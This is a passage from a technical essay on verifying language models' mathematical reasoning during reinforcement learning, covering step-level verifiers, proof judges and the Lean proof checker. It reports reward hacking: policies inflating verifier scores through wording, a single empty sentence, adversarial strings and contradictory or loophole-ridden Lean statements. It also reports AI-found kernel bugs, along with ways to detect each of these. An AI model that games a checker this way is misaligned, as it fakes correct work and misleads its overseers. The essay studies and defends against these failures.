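Continuation labels require computing power instead of labellers' time. Labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions, and Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions. They used a PRM trained on these labels to reward a 7-billion-parameter model after every step. The model's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the PRM and to 31.3% with an outcome reward model. They didn't test an ordinary answer checker as the reward, or assess whether the trained model's reasoning was sound.

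### Judging a whole proof

A judge that reads a complete proof can check whether a later line depends on an earlier mistake, without needing the proof divided into steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* trained such a judge and used it to train a model that writes proofs.

The developers collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

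A verifier can earn the full amount of this reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a 0, even if the faults it describes don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second verifier, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. The first verifier's reward became the product of its scoring accuracy and the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise could reflect analyses that get higher ratings without being more accurate.

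The model that writes proofs, called the generator, also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where *R*ʸ is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*ᶻ rewards a self-assessment that agrees with the verifier's score and describes the faults accurately. The table assumes that the meta-verifier fully approves any self-assessment that agrees with the verifier:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
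|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets 0.24 more for admitting a flaw that the verifier has found than for denying it. But if the verifier has missed the flaw, the generator gets 0.76 for reporting it and 1.00 for calling the proof perfect. The formula therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which encourages honesty only when the verifier is right.

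As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so DeepSeek labelled new proofs by running the verifier many times. If enough analyses found a serious fault and the meta-verifier confirmed it, the proof got the lowest score reported. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got 1. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

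Repeating the analysis helps with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. If the verifier never detects that kind of fault, 64 analyses are no better than one. The blind spot that Moshkov and colleagues suspected in the judges of their olympiad system would have this effect.

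The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians working with DeepSeek marked the proofs, so these results measure the quality of whole arguments, unlike those of Lightman and colleagues. The model used a great deal of computation. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times, which made 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

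Several projects continued this work in 2026. Moshkov and colleagues describe their own olympiad system and Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia uses separate components to write, check and revise proofs, and they credit it with extending the approach from olympiad problems to research mathematics. *ProofVerifier* (2026) presents a framework for verifying proofs written in ordinary language, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to provide step-level supervision for such proofs.

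We can't tell from contest scores how much of the success comes from training the verifier. According to Moshkov and colleagues, Huang and Yang reached gold-medal level in 2025 by having publicly available models check and revise their proofs. Another system, Nomos, did very well on the 2025 Putnam by writing many proofs in parallel and scoring them, without revising them in response to criticism.

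### When the policy learns to please the step verifier

A PRM that is good at choosing among finished solutions can still be a bad reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME problems with GRPO, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With a PRM called Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

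To find out what the policy had learned, they had its responses to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics:

| Responses | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so that part came from wording. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong. It could come from other features that the PRM scores highly, such as elaborate working.

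With a different PRM, from the Qwen team, the policy's output collapsed to a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. This PRM checks steps for errors and gives the solution the score of its worst step. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim has no errors, so it receives the maximum score.

The experiment gave the model an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because AIME problems are so hard that a model of this size had little chance of earning the reward by solving them. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used easier problems and found that the damage depended on the size of the policy. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71.1% on GSM8K after training with an answer checker, but only 31.2% when the product of the PRM's step scores was the sole reward. For a policy with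 7 billion parameters, the two scores were 92.3% and 92.0%.

A PRM can also become less accurate even when the policy does not appear to be exploiting it, because training changes the responses it has to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, PRIME, which found that a fixed PRM loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. They also describe a verifier that works without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably harder to detect. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for problems that combine images and text. Adding a PRM's score to the outcome reward helped early in training, but the benefit faded as the policy changed.

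### Using step scores only when the answers give no signal

Agrawal and colleagues propose VeriGate, a method that limits the PRM's influence. It uses ordinary GRPO with an answer checker whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the PRM only when every answer in the group is wrong and GRPO would provide no learning signal. Before training, every answer was wrong for 45.6% of MATH problems with the smaller policy, and for 82.9% of problems in a harder set.

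When the PRM is in use, each step is credited with its own score and the scores of all later steps:

$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k$$

where *r*ₖ is the PRM's score for step *k* and *S* is the number of steps. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give totals of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The method then subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards, so different steps in one response can get different advantages.

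Adding the same amount to every total in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, as with ordinary GRPO rewards, so a policy gains nothing from a trick that raises all the totals equally. It could still gain by writing more steps. Three steps that score 0.9 each give the first step a total of 2.7, while eight steps that score 0.5 each give it 4.0.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
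|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| PRM only, as one score per response | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| PRM only, as step totals | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

Giving the answer checker priority over the PRM prevents most of the damage, but the PRM adds little on these two tests. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger one, but relative gains are large wherever the starting score is low. The average gains over six tests were about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and most of the smaller policy's gain came from one competition test.

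The method also relies on the PRM where its scores are least reliable. They matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. Whole groups are most likely to fail on these harder problems.

### Outcome and process rewards compared

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds of reward without a PRM. They trained a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for responses much longer than the reference.

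| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 questions | Valid traces, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward led to more right answers, perhaps because a weak model often gets some steps right before it can solve whole problems. The published figures suggest that it led to fewer valid steps, although the abstract reports more. The model trained on process reward alone had the fewest valid traces, and its solutions were the longest and often contradicted themselves. With only 45 questions, the difference between ten valid traces (22%) and 18 (40%) could be due to chance. Matching steps to one reference solution works only where solutions vary little. Even the pairing method for the multiples of 3 would lose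 credit if the reference added from left to right.

Jia and colleagues used a stronger model and added each kind of process reward to an outcome reward. They measured whether the trace led to the answer the model submitted. In one failure, the trace led to −11 but the model submitted 10, which happened to be right.

| Reward | Right answers | Right answers that the trace supports |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
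| Outcome only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Outcome and PRM | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Outcome and a judge's score | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Outcome and a judge's ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The outcome reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from answers that the trace didn't support. The PRM kept answers and traces more consistent but eliminated almost all of the accuracy gain. A model judge did better on both measures, especially when it ranked responses instead of scoring them one at a time.

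The ranking applies only to responses with the right answer. If a judge ranks response A above two others that it ranks equally, A gets an extra 0.5 and each of the others loses 0.25, for total rewards of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Wrong answers still get 0, so the judge can't give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one, whereas a PRM can when it is the only reward. However, this test detects mismatches between a trace and its answer, so it can miss an invalid step in a trace that still supports its answer.

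No type of process reward performed best in all of these experiments. Process rewards did worst when a fixed PRM replaced the answer checker, and best when a stronger judge helped to choose among answers the checker had already accepted. Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with a rubric reward and still reduced unexplained jumps, which suggests that specific criteria can make a judge safer to rely on.

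The better judges also need more compute. A PRM has to process every response, and in VeriGate it had more than four times as many parameters as the smaller policy it was training. A judge that explains its verdict also has to generate text. Ranking reduces the compute needed because the judge handles all the right answers to a problem together, instead of judging up to eight responses separately.

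### What to test a step verifier against

A step verifier needs testing against careful human judgments of individual steps. Testing how well it picks right answers is not enough, because a verifier that measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer can do well at that. The test set should include right answers with flawed reasoning, valid solutions that take an unusual route, and traces with abandoned attempts. Otherwise, a verifier could score well by matching the expected final answer or outline.

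Small edits to a solution can show what a verifier responds to. Rewording a solution should not change its score, and Tiwari and colleagues found that it hardly did for either the Skywork or the Qwen PRM. But inserting an unjustified assumption lowered the Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen PRM. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by just 0.07, so its score barely depended on whether the solution addressed the problem.

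Even a verifier that passes such tests may fail in training. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. They found one that raised Skywork's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but none that worked on the Qwen PRM. Yet the Qwen PRM gave the maximum score to an empty sentence. A short training run, with an answer checker monitoring accuracy, would have exposed this weakness.

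A second PRM that plays no part in the reward can also help detect when a policy has learned to exploit the first. In the VeriGate experiments, responses from a policy trained only on the Qwen PRM's scores averaged 0.51 on that PRM but 0.03 on Math-Shepherd. Responses from the VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The first policy's large gap suggests that it had learned to score well on the Qwen PRM rather than to reason better. This check could fail if the two PRMs were trained in similar ways and miss the same errors.

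Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors during training. For a step verifier, this means having people label new traces as the policy changes. More than one person should label each trace, since the raters in Uesato and colleagues' study disagreed about most of the flaws that either reported, even on school word problems.

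## Does a formal proof checker close the gap?

A proof checker needs a formal proof, unlike a step verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this checking by hand, but it takes so many steps that mathematicians generally leave it to a computer.

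### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. The claim about the roots of the cubic from earlier could look like this:

```
theorem cubic_roots (x : ℤ) :
    x^3 - 4*x^2 - 19*x - 14 = 0 ↔ x = 7 ∨ x = -1 ∨ x = -2
```

This means that for every integer *x*, the equation holds exactly when *x* is 7, −1 or −2. One proof has three steps:

1. Rewrite the left side as (*x* − 7)(*x* + 1)(*x* + 2).
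2. Apply the theorem that a product of integers is 0 exactly when one of its factors is 0.
3. Solve *x* − 7 = 0, *x* + 1 = 0 and *x* + 2 = 0.

The theorem in step 2 comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. People and models usually write proofs with *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "prove this by algebra". Each tactic generates a much more detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that proof. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions and theorems that have already passed. A bug in a tactic therefore does little harm, because the kernel should reject any invalid proof the tactic generates. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small trusted component around which the rest of Lean is built.

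A formal proof checker rejects the flawed steps that an answer checker misses. It rejects the false sum 3 + 6 + 9 = 19 even if a later error cancels it. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 would require a theorem that shared digits cancel, which can't be proved because it is false. So a proof of the formal statement passes the check if and only if it is sound.

This also strengthens the theorem by Wen and colleagues, in which sound reasoning passes with probability *a* and unsound reasoning with probability *b*. A correct proof checker makes *b* zero, so training favors sound proofs whenever any of them pass. But *a* can be far below 1, because a good mathematical idea still fails if its Lean version contains a syntax error or skips a step that the tactics can't fill in.

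### From an informal problem to a score

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem through five stages. The problem is stated in ordinary language, someone translates it into Lean, a model writes a proof, the kernel accepts or rejects the proof, and an evaluation program adds up the passes. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth stage.

Automatic checks of five widely used Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions and about 10,000 problems. Of these findings, 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

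The 4,833 findings include duplicates and false alarms, so they aren't a count of faulty problems. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of one benchmark, miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements in a different order, so their 74 findings count twice. One statement can also trigger several warnings. Many warnings are false alarms, because the check flags a division whenever it can't prove that the denominator isn't zero. When a language model reviewed the warnings for one benchmark, it dismissed 35% of them. Half of the 398 proven faults are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench.

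The faults can enter at almost any stage:

| Stage | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | The source is wrong | A formula for the solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* has two variables swapped |
| Translation | Part of the task is missing | An olympiad problem asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality, but the Lean statement contains only the inequality |
| Translation | A condition is missing | A problem about 997 points in a plane allows all of them to be the same point, which makes the claim false |
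| Translation | The conditions contradict each other | A repeating word must have no period smaller than *N*, and 0 counts as a period |
| Translation | Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic | Subtraction stops at zero |
| Proof checking | The file gives the answer away | An axiom asserts the statement that the model has to prove |
| Maintenance | Versions multiply | Papers often don't say which version of miniF2F they used |

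The contradictory conditions come from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period and no word can meet the condition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a short proof could "solve" this olympiad problem without any combinatorics. The error has since been corrected.

Deciding whether an omission matters can take some mathematics. One theorem in the audit is that for any linear map on a space *V*, some subspace meets the map's null space only at zero and still produces the map's whole range. The Lean version omits the condition that *V* is finite-dimensional, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call essential. However, the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice, which follows from Lean's standard axioms, implies that every subspace has a complement. The Lean statement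 is therefore correct and more general than the textbook's.

Language models can help find bad translations. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. A suspiciously easy proof can be a better clue. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, quickly proved the Lean statement of one of Paul Erdős's open problems. The statement turned out to be weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

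### A subtraction that stops at zero

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. When one natural number is subtracted from a smaller one, Lean defines the result as 0. So

$$(2-3)+3 = 0+3 = 3$$

in Lean's natural numbers, while in the integers it is −1 + 3 = 2. A proof that the result is 3 will pass, and under Lean's definition it should.

One problem in a benchmark called FormalMath shows how this can ruin a translation. Let *M* be the set of numbers of the form *a*² + 1 and *N* the set of numbers of the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. The task is to prove that *M* lies inside *N*. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, which changes the first few members of *N*:

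| *b* | *b*² − 4*b* + 5, ordinary arithmetic | *b*² − 4*b* + 5, Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

*M* consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. The claim is true in ordinary arithmetic, where *N* contains all of these and also 1. In the Lean version, *N* starts at 5 and lacks 2, so the claim is false and *N* is a subset of *M* instead. Using integers instead of natural numbers would fix the statement.

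Lean has similar conventions for other operations. For example, it defines both 2/0 and the square root of −1 as 0. Possible division by zero was the most common finding in the audit, with 1,518 cases, compared with 796 for subtraction.

Such errors can make a benchmark score too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults by hand. Two models had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, some translations were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the models' scores.

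If an error makes a statement false, every response fails during training and the policy learns nothing from that group. If an error makes the statement's conditions contradict each other, the policy can earn the reward by deriving the contradiction and ignoring the problem. It can then exploit every other problem with contradictory conditions in the same way.

### When the checker itself fails

Even when the formal statement is faithful, the software can report success without a valid proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in one of Lean's search commands could make Lean stop processing a theorem before the proof reached the kernel, without the usual warning that something was missing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. The evaluation counted these proofs even though the kernel had not accepted them.

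They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases the reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for this, since a model that is stuck might use a search command without trying to exploit a loophole. Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to.

Bugs in the kernel are rarer but more serious, and AI models have become good at finding them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The proof relied on a kernel bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug.

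The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, cites this as a reason to doubt that second checkers are useful. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed a different bug in each program, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have helped.

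De Moura's argument is convincing for accidental errors, because two separately written programs are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same proof. It is weaker against a deliberate search for a proof that fools both programs. Kumar could not rule out that his model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lean's developers have since made checking stricter. A tool called comparator tests whether a submission proves exactly the required statement and uses only permitted axioms. Lean's release notes (2026) recommend it for checking proofs that might be dishonest. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction.

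The proof about con-leche still relies on the consistency of ordinary set theory and on the official kernel, which checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in both languages.

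### Proofs as rewards

To use Lean as a verifier, a designer gives the policy a formal statement and asks for a proof. The reward is 1 if Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof of that statement, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then works as it does with an answer checker, but no one has to supply a reference answer or a worked solution.

The reward program needs to check more than whether Lean reports an error. Benchmark files often put `sorry` in place of the missing proof, which makes Lean accept the statement without one. Later code can then cite the statement as if it were proved, so a policy could "prove" a problem by citing the problem itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a different keyword, which records the statement without making it available to cite. They also recommend listing the axioms behind every accepted proof and using the strictest available checks in the reward.

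The supply of formal statements also limits proof checkers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib. One reason to use judges that read informal proofs, despite their errors, is that they don't need formal statements.

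Most problems in training sets require an answer, not a proof, but a formal proof can still help decide the reward. In the JURY-RL scheme, the policy answers a problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. The responses that gave this answer are rewarded only if a formal proof confirms it. Suppose the problem is to add up the multiples of 5 between 1 and 20, and five of eight responses give 50. The system translates the claim that the sum is 50 into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, those five responses are rewarded. With a majority vote alone, a common wrong answer would be rewarded too, and training would make it more common.

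However, the scheme depends on an accurate translation. Lean's `range 20` means the numbers from 0 to 19. A translation that used it for "between 1 and 20" would leave out 20, the last multiple, and Lean would confirm a sum of 30. The scheme would then reward a policy that made the same off-by-one mistake. Shared mistakes are plausible when similar language models write the answers and the translations.

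Gupta and Joshi cite a precision of 84.5% for a pipeline that automatically translates answers and then proves them. About 15 of every 100 answers it confirmed were therefore wrong, even though a proof checker had accepted a proof for each. Rule-based answer checkers reached about 99% on mathematics, but they had reference answers. The 84.5% applies to the whole pipeline, not just the translation. It also depends on how many of the candidate answers were correct, and would probably be lower on harder problems.

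### A valid proof can follow a faulty argument

In schemes like JURY-RL, the formal proof confirms only the answer. The system uses the proof to produce its own answer key, so the earlier doubts about right answers reached through flawed reasoning still apply.

Even when the policy writes the Lean proof itself, the kernel doesn't check the reasoning trace that precedes the proof. The policy might wrongly argue in the trace that 7 is the only root of the cubic, then try different tactics until it finds a correct proof. GRPO would give the faulty trace the same positive advantage as the proof.

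The same distinction applies to published mathematics. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, separate two tasks that people tend to confuse. In the easier one, an AI system starts with a correct Lean statement of a theorem and uses an informal proof to produce any Lean proof that passes. In the harder one, the system must translate the informal argument itself into Lean, preserving its meaning throughout. Success at the easier task doesn't show that the informal proof was right, because the system may have repaired or replaced parts of it.

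Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hales includes the blow-up result (for fluids pushed by an outside force) in his list of formalised theorems. The two positions are compatible because Lean can establish the theorem without checking the written argument for it.

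Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether a program finishes, so no method can translate every text faithfully. Experts can still compare one short statement with its translation, and for a famous theorem that may be all they need to do.

### Fermat, Riemann and the enormous theorem

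Several computer-checked proofs from 2026 show that some statements are much harder to check than others. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but it can still contain an error that is easy to miss. Xena gives this incorrect version: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

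Someone would have noticed this mistake, because the statement is false and no proof of it could pass the checker. Mistakes that leave a statement true but too weak are more dangerous. Anthropic's proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it on his own machine. He compiled it after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

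The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, for four reasons:

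1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. The checker Nanoda checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Claude had also written much of con-leche, another of the checkers, but the verdict doesn't depend on it because checkers written by other people gave the same result.

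Other formal statements take much more work to check. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but someone who read only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

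The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 places required a noteworthy departure from the literature. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one.

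The theorem mathematicians had relied on was true, but its published proof contained faulty steps, much as a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Human readers had missed some of these faults for decades, but the agents using a proof checker could not continue until they had dealt with them.

The statement of the classification is harder to check than its proof. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups, and its author had not met anyone who had carefully checked those 26. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for some errors. If a definition accidentally left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. A definition that was too broad would be harder to detect, because the theorem would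 be weaker but still true.

### Correct but not yet understood

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge did not publish a written version of the Riemann proof because Claude's attempts at readable text came to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, reading them would take almost 14 years. The magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anybody fully understood it. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously.

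The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Riemann hypothesis or any of its other Millennium Prize Problems. On December 4, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledges that it wrote the prize rules when formal verification was much less developed, but maintains that their principles remain valid and concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The update doesn't announce a decision about the prize.

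The institute wants mathematicians to learn why the hypothesis is true and to find ideas they can use elsewhere. It doesn't dispute the proof, but the kernel's verdict can't give them that understanding or those ideas. Training a policy on that verdict doesn't encourage it to provide them either, since a proof of 17 million lines earns the same reward as a proof of one page. To get proofs that people can follow, a designer would have to reward clarity separately and have a person or a model judge assess it.
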